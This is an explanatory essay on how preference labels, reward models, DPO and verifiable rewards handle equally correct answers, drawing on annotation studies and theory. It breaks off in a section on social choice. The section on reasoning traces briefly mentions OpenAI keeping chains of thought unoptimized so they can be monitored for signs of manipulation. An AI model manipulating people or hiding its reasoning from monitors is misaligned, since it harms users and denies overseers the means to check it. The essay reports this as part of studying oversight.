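# Ranking equally correct model answers: human judgement and what helps a model learn

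## Training on preferences and on correct answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. They add those abilities in a second phase, post-training, for which they need some signal of which answers are good. They can give the model example answers to copy, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, or, where a question has a definite answer, use a program to check the model's answer.

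A question with a definite answer can have many correct solutions. For the question "What is 15 per cent of 80?", solution A is the single line 0.15 × 80 = 12. Solution B takes 10 per cent of 80, which is 8, adds half of that, which is 4, to get 12, and then checks that 12/80 = 0.15. Someone who wants a model to learn from one of these solutions has to decide which is better, and people who read solutions may not need the same thing as models that train on them.

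### Copying and comparing

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model to reproduce given example responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the data as pairs of prompt and response, and the objective as next-token prediction. The loss for each token of the example is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training lowers the total, so the model learns from the text of the example itself. Whoever picks the examples chooses between solutions A and B, perhaps without noticing. If the example is solution A, the model becomes more likely to write "0.15 × 80", and the loss has no term for the fact that solution B was equally correct.

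Good examples are laborious to write, and judging is usually easier. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, points out that people can often tell which of two answers is better well before they could produce the better one themselves. A preference label is a record of such a judgement: for one prompt and two responses, it states which response the judge found better. For the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to each prompt, which they put in order. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. (Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73 per cent of the time.)

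Lambert describes two scales on which people rate their preference between answers. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, has eight points and no tie, so people must favour one answer. Most developers then reduce the ratings they collect to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This matters for solutions A and B, because a very slight preference between them is recorded in the same way as a preference for a right answer over a wrong one.

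To get from comparisons to a score, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

chance of preferring A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), averaged over all pairs, where w is the winner of a comparison and l the loser. Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding five points to both changes nothing, so a score is not a grade in any absolute sense.

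The assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) note in *Preference learning made easy* that if judges prefer X to Y with probability 0.6 and Y to Z with probability 0.7, Bradley–Terry requires them to prefer X to Z with probability of about 0.778. Real judges need not behave this way. Near ties, meaning pairs of equal or almost equal quality such as A and B, are also a delicate case for the theory.

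Developers then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them by predicting what the labellers would have chosen, and training shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. A penalty limits this shift. It equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

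Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The objective just described has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response is the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this gives the reward of a response as β·log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where p is the response's probability under the model in training and q its probability under the starting model. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

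−log σ( β·log(p(w)/q(w)) − β·log(p(l)/q(l)) )

DPO trains directly on the preference label. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, more strongly when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the first step p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same weight, however slight the judge's preference was. If a labeller slightly preferred B to A, DPO will push the model away from A even though A is also correct.

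Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without further assumptions, the only evaluation of a model that follows from preference data is a form of win rate, which measures how often judges prefer the model's responses to a competitor's. A high win rate shows that judges like the responses, but not that another model would learn more from them.

### Rewarding the right answer

For arithmetic, all this machinery may seem unnecessary, since a program can compare the final answer with 12. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as part of an open training recipe, keeps the reinforcement learning and the penalty but replaces the reward model with a fixed rule:

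v = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The reward depends on whether the answer passes the check, and the Tülu team set α, the reward for passing, to 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that goes with Lambert's course, gives the example of a model adding up the primes below 20. A simple pattern-matching rule extracts 77 from the box at the end of the response, and the reward is 1 however the model got there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the founding idea as grading the final answer and letting the model work out how to reach it.

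Rewarding models for correct answers works very well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

The drawback is that every correct solution gets the same reward. DeepSeek's algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and gives every response an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the group for the percentage question contains solution A, solution B, a third correct solution and a wrong one, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training reinforces A and B equally. If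 all four are correct, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

*F-GRPO* (2026) likewise defines a reward that depends only on final correctness. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, regard this as a defect, because a flawed argument that reaches the right number by luck earns as much as a sound one. Even when A and B earn the same reward, the model's existing habits can still favour one of them. A model that writes A nine times as often as B is rewarded for A nine times as often, so training can entrench whatever it already tended to write.

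The Tülu team tried adding a reward model's scores to the automatic check on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and got worse results than with the check alone. This suggests that noisy scores can hurt training, but it is a weak test of whether human preferences could help, because the team didn't ask people to compare correct solutions.

Most developers seem to use preferences to train for open-ended quality and automatic checks to train for correctness. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model for open-ended quality, where no exact check exists, and adds a penalty for excessive length. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt has a programmatic check. The developers trained no reward model because they feared its noise would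 outweigh the signal. Lambert notes that developers can build preference pairs for mathematics automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. DeepSeek drew the pairs for its helpfulness reward model only from non-reasoning questions, had another model judge each pair four times, and discarded those without a clear margin. It would have excluded a choice between A and B because the question requires reasoning and neither answer wins by a clear margin.

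### Three meanings of "better"

If a developer does want to choose, one meaning of "better" is clarity to readers, or how easily people follow a solution, as measured by their ratings or choices. A reader at ease with decimals may pick A because it is short, while someone who does percentages in their head may find B more natural and like the check at the end.

Another is usefulness in training, or how much a given model's accuracy on new problems rises after training on a solution. One could measure this without relying on readers' opinions by training one copy of a model on many solutions written like A and another copy on solutions to the same problems written like B, then testing both on new percentage problems. B might help more if the model makes mistakes when multiplying decimals, because B replaces one hard step with several easy ones. It might also help less, since halving and adding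 is easy for 15 per cent but awkward for 17. Both predictions are guesses that the experiment would need to test.

The last is usefulness in answering: how much having a piece of reasoning in its context raises a model's chance of answering correctly. Here the model's parameters stay as they are. One puts A or B in the prompt as an in-context example, a solved problem placed before a new one, and then poses the new one, say 35 per cent of 60. (Posing the original question again would be a poor test, because both solutions already contain the 12.)

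Both kinds of usefulness are relative to a particular model, so a claim that B is more useful than A has to specify the model. Mei and colleagues measured how much a correct solution, placed in the prompt, raised the probability a model gave to good reference solutions of other problems. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gain was positive at every level of quality and far larger than for a model with 1.5 billion. In both models, however, solutions that an AI judge had rated higher brought larger gains. The size of the gain depended on the model, but the broad ordering did not, at least for these two models of the same family, each of which the researchers scored on its own solutions.

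The dispute is over how far the three meanings agree. There is a reasonable case that they mostly do. Mei and colleagues start from the idea that a coherent and complete solution shows a pattern that carries over to other problems, while a muddled one does not, and such a pattern would probably help a human reader too. DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, skipped supervised fine-tuning before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's improved AIME scores show that a model can do without such guidance, but they do not by themselves show that the guidance would have done harm.

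### The response and the reasoning trace

How much weight readers' judgement deserves also depends on which text they are judging, because many current models write two. The first is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, which many researchers call a chain of thought. The second is the response for the user. DeepSeek used a short example of this format for another model to imitate. In the example, the model is asked for 5+4 and first writes three plain sentences that start at 5, add 4 and reach 9. The response then restates the problem, sets out two numbered steps and puts the 9 in a box.

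A response is written for the user, so if users prefer response B to response A, that is almost enough to show that B is better. A reasoning trace is meant to get the model to the right answer, and most users never read it. Developers usually hide traces, as the programmer Ronacher observes, and those available from open-weight models can be long and confusing. People's preferences can still help judge a trace, but only with a further argument, for instance that traces people find clear also help the model.

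DeepSeek made roughly this distinction when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while its safety reward model also scored the trace. But DeepSeek also made the traces easier for people to read. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, mainly for the sake of the product, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style. Because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. It kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people found the result more readable. Readability and accuracy conflicted here, but the effect was small, and the share of words in the right language is a crude measure of clarity.

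OpenAI had a different reason for keeping users' preferences away from the trace. When it introduced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs of manipulation, and that this required leaving the model free to express its reasoning unaltered. It hid the raw trace and taught the model to carry any useful ideas over into the answer. In 2026 OpenAI still aimed to avoid strong optimization pressure directly on traces, partly, it said, to keep them legible. So people do have a stake in reading traces, but as overseers, who need a trace to be legible and informative, and it can be both without being the one a customer would pick.

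Other developers treat reasoning traces in different ways. According to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the developers of Qwen3 removed traces with guesswork or incomprehensible text from their starting examples. MiniMax trained the traces of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. The reward model favoured length, so the company had to keep recalibrating it. Several other developers do not state whether their reward models are given the trace, so it is hard to know whether a preference for one output over another was based on the answer alone or also on the trace.

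## What annotation records show when both answers are acceptable

People who label preference data often face pairs like solutions A and B, where neither response is wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people compare two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Annotators were to call a response "slightly better" only if both responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. That was the average verdict on about a third of the pairs. For another 22 per cent, the average was zero because annotators preferred different responses. So more than half of the pairs were near ties, at least on average.

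A preference label on a near tie can mislead because different people may disagree, the same person may choose differently on another day, or people may agree only because they share a liking for long, neatly formatted or confident answers. Hiring more annotators reveals disagreement and repeating the questions reveals reversals, but neither reveals a shared bias, because it looks the same as reliable agreement.

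Most of the evidence comes from open-ended requests, such as recipes and explanations, so it applies to A and B only indirectly. It also comes from ratings of finished responses. Readers rated reasoning traces in other experiments.

### When people disagree

Developers usually publish one combined verdict for each pair of responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores.

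A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. On this definition, 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The exclusion removes many near ties, so the share of pairs on which annotators split at all is presumably higher. Agreement was low. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

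The researchers read samples of diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
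| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets and the most obvious difference between A and B. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error.

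The samples were small, and the researchers assigned the causes of disagreement from their own reading of each pair. When three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. The argument also has a gap, because disagreement between people who judge a pair only once could come from settled tastes or from choices they would not repeat. The best evidence for settled tastes is that on 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

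Reward models handle such pairs badly. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority verdicts and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the model gave the higher-scoring response an average 79 per cent chance of winning. Where most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 66 per cent. This figure cannot fall below 50 because it always refers to the higher-scoring response, so part of the lead is probably noise. Training on every individual judgement lowered the average to 58 per cent for ties, but also to 67 per cent for agreed winners.

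The result for split opinions is more worrying. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict the scores themselves scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When people held strong and opposite preferences, the gap was 1.34, much closer to that for an agreed winner. If three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, a developer who trains on the majority verdict may well end up with a reward model that scores A as clearly better.

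The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts both an average and a spread for each response. They tested how often a model rated a pair that annotators strongly disagreed on as more disputed than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while the new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The new model also predicted preferences as well as the ordinary models did, but it still misses much of the disagreement.

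### When the same person chooses again

Few studies have annotators judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so on a small scale. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to personal facts about the participant and the other without.

Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). Where they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 per cent). Where they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent), not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

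Ten people is a small sample. With only 29 slight preferences, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 40 and 75 per cent, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counts as a failure to repeat the choice, so outright reversals may be rarer than 32 per cent.

The task was also different. Participants judged how an assistant used their personal details, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. People choosing between two solutions to a percentage problem might be more consistent, because less depends on mood, or less consistent, because the solutions are so similar.

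Even so, the retest is a reason to doubt that every disagreement reflects different tastes. Suppose someone picks one of two answers 80 per cent of the time. They will repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the rate in the retest. Two people with this same preference will also agree 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs, a figure that people with similar but slightly inconsistent preferences could produce. Inconsistency is a less convincing explanation where annotators hold strong and opposite preferences.

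The researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" judgements because they considered the slight ones too inconsistent.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

People's verdicts also depend on the form of the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single responses on a scale from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. They then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4. The two methods agreed in only 41 per cent of 500 comparisons by people.

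Bansal and colleagues report disagreement between ratings and direct comparisons for about 60 per cent of pairs. Most of it was mild, since in 45 per cent of pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14 per cent, which is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner. These conflicts were concentrated among responses of similar quality. In one example, people who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

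These conflicts may partly reflect differences between the people who rated and the people who compared. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 annotators do both tasks, at different times, on 720 pairs. An annotator's two verdicts matched exactly in 60 per cent of cases and were compatible in 88 per cent, counting a tie as compatible with either winner. Two different annotators who both compared the responses directly gave the same verdict in 59 per cent. By raw agreement, changing the task altered the verdict about as often as changing the annotator, although kappa was 0.50 within one person and 0.40 between two, which suggests that the person matters somewhat more.

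Annotators also disagreed on different pairs in the two formats. Of the pairs on which they disagreed strongly in one format, only about a quarter also caused disagreement in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the pairs. That may be too strong, because they did not repeat either task in the same format, and the retest after three days suggests that some verdicts would have changed anyway.

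The evaluation format affects which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses one at a time, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

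Comparison seems to pick up differences that ratings miss. In HelpSteer2, annotators often gave both responses the same helpfulness score, but Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5 per cent of these cases the annotators still consistently preferred one when comparing them directly. An annotator could likewise give A and B full marks and still prefer one, though a consistent preference can also come from following a rule.

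### Agreement by rule

Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritise following the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. Annotators could not declare a tie between two valid responses, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences.

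Under these guidelines, an annotator who finds A and B otherwise equal must pick A because it is shorter. Five conscientious annotators would all pick A, but their agreement wouldn't show whether people find A easier to follow. Another developer could just as reasonably tell annotators to prefer a solution that includes a check of its answer, and they would then always pick B.

A longer list of principles does not necessarily settle more cases. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, applied 21 written principles to pairs of responses from two safety datasets, with GPT-4o judging which response followed each principle better. They distinguish three groups of pairs: those where the principles agree, those where the principles conflict, and those where no principle favours either response. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the third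 group, the annotator is free to choose, and no stated reason can explain the choice. If correctness were the only principle, A and B would fall into this group. Adding "be brief" and "check your work" would move them into the group where the principles conflict.

Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs on which the principles agreed. Human labels went against the principles in 29 per cent of such cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and in 14 per cent for general preferences in another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which seems harsh because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles, and any mistake GPT-4o made in applying them would count as a human lapse.

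### Shared tastes in length, format and tone

A preference for one style can also spread without any rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a logistic model to see which features of an answer predicted people's clear preferences. Headings and length, both matters of presentation, were the strongest predictors, stronger than the relevance of the personal facts, which the study set out to investigate. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.9, and the same increase in relative length multiplied them by about 1.8.

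These are correlations, and a longer answer may also contain more useful material. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily separate length from quality. The model covers only "much better" judgements, so it does not show how much length affects judgements when two answers are nearly tied.

Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found no discernible difference in length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected. But they took all their responses from one small model and capped them at 128 tokens. A current chatbot can produce several screens of headings and bullet points, so the two results may well be compatible.

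Even if people prefer longer answers on average, many could still disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that people often differ over how much detail they want, so correcting for length in every label would make the labels worse for readers who really did prefer the fuller answer.

Annotators' explanations are of limited help here. Wang and colleagues collected written reasons for each choice and had a language model classify them. About 61 per cent discussed correctness, 24 per cent length or concision, and 6 per cent stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Only 0.3 per cent mentioned how authoritative a response was. The researchers take the low figure for style as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. That may be so, but people can be swayed by a confident tone without noticing it, and have little reason to write it down if they do.

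The size of any bias towards confidence therefore remains unclear. Measuring it would require giving people the same solution in a confident and a hesitant version, which none of these studies did.

The order of presentation seems to matter less. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6 per cent of the time and the first won 36.5 per cent. This could be a bias towards the response people read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar lean, but towards the first response. It also appeared when annotators rated each response alone, which suggests those responses were better.

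### Repairing the labels

Some procedures for collecting annotations more carefully clearly help, but they help with different problems. The easiest problem to fix is a mistaken judgement about which response is correct.

Take the option to declare a tie. People use it: in direct comparisons, they chose it for 20 per cent of judgements in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data and for 31 per cent in Bansal and colleagues'. It spares annotators from inventing a preference between A and B. It does not make them agree, since MultiPref had a tie option and 39 per cent of its pairs still diverged. Nor can the usual training loss learn from a tie, so Bansal and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training on comparisons. (Whether a learner could gain anything from ties is a theoretical question.)

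Developers can also keep the strength of each preference instead of reducing it to "chosen" and "rejected". Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to whether annotators had found the winner slightly better, better or much better. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This weighting limits the damage from an arbitrary choice between A and B. The higher score does not show that slight preferences are right, because the test mostly measures whether reward models can tell good responses from worse ones.

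Filtering produces the highest agreement figures. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these were far apart and the 22 per cent that averaged zero. This raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88 by removing disagreements, without any annotator changing their mind. Filtering is a sensible way to prepare training data, but the higher kappa applies only to the remaining pairs, not to the near ties among those removed.

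The most ambitious fix is to give annotators better tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators used search engines, language models and guidelines written for each pair. They had to check facts on the web and have a language model run code to check programs, but they made the final judgement themselves. If an annotator could not decide which response was better, the team discarded the pair. One common case was a vague request where both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words.

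Liu and colleagues then had the pairs relabelled by several methods and measured how often each method matched the original labels. They separated objective pairs, which have uncontroversial labels, from subjective ones.

| Method of annotation | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
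| The same, with similar human-labelled examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

Language models with human curation scored six points higher than people working without these tools on objective pairs, but only one point higher on subjective pairs. This would be expected if the tools mainly help with checking facts, calculations and code. Retrieving similar examples added another six points on objective pairs and seven on subjective pairs. The examples probably help on subjective pairs by showing how this team decided similar cases. That makes the labels more uniform, but it doesn't show that another team would decide the same way.

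The evaluation also favours the assisted methods, because the people who made the original labels could use language models and the retrieved examples came from the same collection of labels. The figures therefore measure how well a method reproduces this team's verdicts, not its accuracy against an independent standard. They also exclude pairs that the annotators found undecidable.

Still, careful human labels did improve the reward models. After eight rounds of curation, a model trained on data that the team had filtered and corrected with human guidance averaged 83 on a set of benchmarks, compared with about 74.5 for the same approach without human guidance. Liu and colleagues observe that the benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, so the gain shows that human judgement is valuable where one response is better. They also report that, in early experiments they did not pursue, reward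 models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. If so, unresolved disagreement over near ties could contribute to a bias towards style.

Using expert annotators only partly solves the problem, for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues found that people without the relevant knowledge could not judge some mathematical and technical pairs at all, and experts would do better on those pairs. Expertise adds little for A and B, because anyone with a calculator can confirm that both reach 12.

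A more specific question could make the choice less arbitrary. For example, annotators could judge which solution a twelve-year-old new to percentages would follow more easily, and researchers could test that judgement with children of that age.

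## What a ranking can tell a learner: theoretical results

A single choice between two almost equal solutions carries very little information, even if annotators are careful and the question is specific. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to calculate the amount.

### Counting labels for a near tie

If solutions A and B have the same score, judges choose each half the time. If B's score is 0.2 higher, they choose B about 55 per cent of the time. A developer needs roughly 780 independent labels on this one pair to tell these cases apart, assuming a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. For a gap of 1, about 35 labels are enough. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, so a gap of 0.1 would require more than 3,000.

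Annotation projects collect a few labels per pair. If each judge has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better solution, the majority of five judges picks it only 59 per cent of the time.

A reward model can pool labels from pairs that differ in the same way. If one solution in each pair checks its answer and the other does not, for instance, the 780 labels can come from 780 different pairs. This pooling is why preference training works with one label per pair. It also lets the model learn a length bias, because thousands of pairs differ in length.

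Suppose, for illustration, that every judge favours a shorter solution as if it scored 0.5 points higher. If A and B are equally good, judges choose A, the shorter solution, 62 per cent of the time. A learner that sees only the choices will fit a gap of 0.5 and treat it as quality. If B is really better by 0.2, A still leads by 0.3, and judges choose it 57 per cent of the time. More labels only make the learner more certain that A is better. The bias is also easier to detect than the true difference, because about 130 labels are enough to distinguish 62 per cent from 50.

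### Training on ties

Developers could expose the bias with pairs of responses they knew to be equally good but different in length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such pairs in the training data and choosing each winner at random, with equal probability.

Let m be the gap between the scores a model gives the two responses. With both labels equally likely, the average loss is

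−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. Suppose the model has learned to favour A by 0.5. A label with A as the winner pushes the gap up with a force proportional to 0.38, and a label with B as the winner pushes it down with a force proportional to 0.62. On average the gap shrinks, and the push fades as the gap approaches zero. If A and B differ only in appearance, the model can close the gap only by giving appearance less weight.

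The theory behind this describes each response by a list of features. Some determine its quality, and others, which the paper calls spurious, only tend to accompany quality in the training data. The model's score is a weighted sum of the features, and DPO adjusts the weights. Moya and colleagues assume that the scores stay close to their starting values, so they can replace the logistic curve with a straight line and solve for the weights exactly. They find that DPO generically gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data, for two reasons. First, preferred responses may be shorter on average, so brevity directly predicts which response is preferred. Second, length may correlate with the features that determine quality, in which case DPO gives length some of the weight that those features should get. Neither effect does harm while the correlation lasts, but both do harm when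 the model meets problems on which the good solutions are long.

The word "generically" allows for an important exception. Suppose that choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, that only quality affects them, and that the model has a feature for everything that makes up quality. The two effects then cancel, and the loss is lowest at the true weights, which include a zero for length, however closely length and quality are correlated. The result therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to fail, for example because judges like short answers, or because length stands in for an aspect of quality that the model cannot detect. Both seem likely in practice, but correlation alone is not a reason to reject preference data.

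Some evidence comes from less artificial data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference pairs drawn from a pool of models with pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. With only two models, DPO seems to have learned the models' habits as well as the intended preference, and this hindered improvement. Balancing the styles helps only in part. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which presents a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses, but acknowledges that some weight can still go to style because style correlates with facts.

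How much ties help depends on how many there are and how strongly they differ in appearance. In the simplest case, the weight on spurious features shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ measures how much appearance varies within them, and s measures how much it varies within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, the fraction is 0.75 when appearance varies as much within ties as within ordinary pairs, and 0.375 when it varies five times as much.

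Moya and colleagues also tested the method on a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on which was better but correlated closely with it in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly in 92 per cent of cases like those in training, but in only 64 per cent when the researchers reversed the correlation. After training with ties, it chose correctly in 92 per cent of the first kind of case and 87 per cent of the second.

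Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and that a few ties increase the reliance on appearance. One rule that takes little computation is to pick the ties whose two responses a model trained without ties scores furthest apart. With 500 ties picked this way, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for 500 random ones. In a second task, they added emojis to existing chat responses, and the same rule raised accuracy from 59 to 68 per cent. In both tasks they had decided in advance what counted as appearance. They leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

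That is a serious gap, because a biased judge will label the wrong pairs as ties. If a judge who favours brevity by 0.5 calls two responses equal, the longer one is better by 0.5. Training on that pair as a tie teaches the model the judge's bias. If judges take more care over ties than over ordinary choices, the method can still correct the extra bias in the ordinary choices, but it cannot correct the bias that remains in the ties.

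A developer could instead study each near tie to find the slightly better response. But this would again require the 780 labels, and when two responses are so close, a small bias can easily determine which one is labelled better. Random labels avoid this bias because each response is equally likely to win. A developer could also look for pairs in which the better response is longer, which would correct a bias towards brevity faster than ties do. That only works for biases the developer can identify, and too many such pairs would teach the model to favour length. Ties can reduce the weight on a feature nobody thought of, as long as some tied pairs differ in it, and they do not push the weight past zero.

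Before training on ties can help, someone has to decide which differences between solutions matter. A developer who cares only about correctness can treat solutions A and B as a tie, and the model will learn to give less weight to length. But if solutions like B train a student better because they include a check, the tie also teaches the model to ignore something useful.

### Questions as voters

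Perfect labels would remove all these problems, but the learner could still end up with a poor model. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the judge never errs and will compare any number of responses.

These theoretical results treat post-training as routing. They assume that a pretrained model has a fixed set of abilities, such as solving a problem directly or working through it with frequent checks, and that post-training changes only which ability the model applies to which question. The model cannot tell all questions apart, so it has to treat many of them alike. Each response has a numerical value, which may combine correctness, readability and other qualities. The judge sees the values but reports only which of two responses has the higher one.

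This resembles an election in which the questions are the voters, the abilities are the candidates, and each voter's ranking depends on how well the abilities answer that question. If every pair of abilities is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the highest score to the ability that wins the most comparisons. That ability is also the winner under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also finds that, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model trained on a Bradley–Terry reward puts all its probability on the Borda winner.

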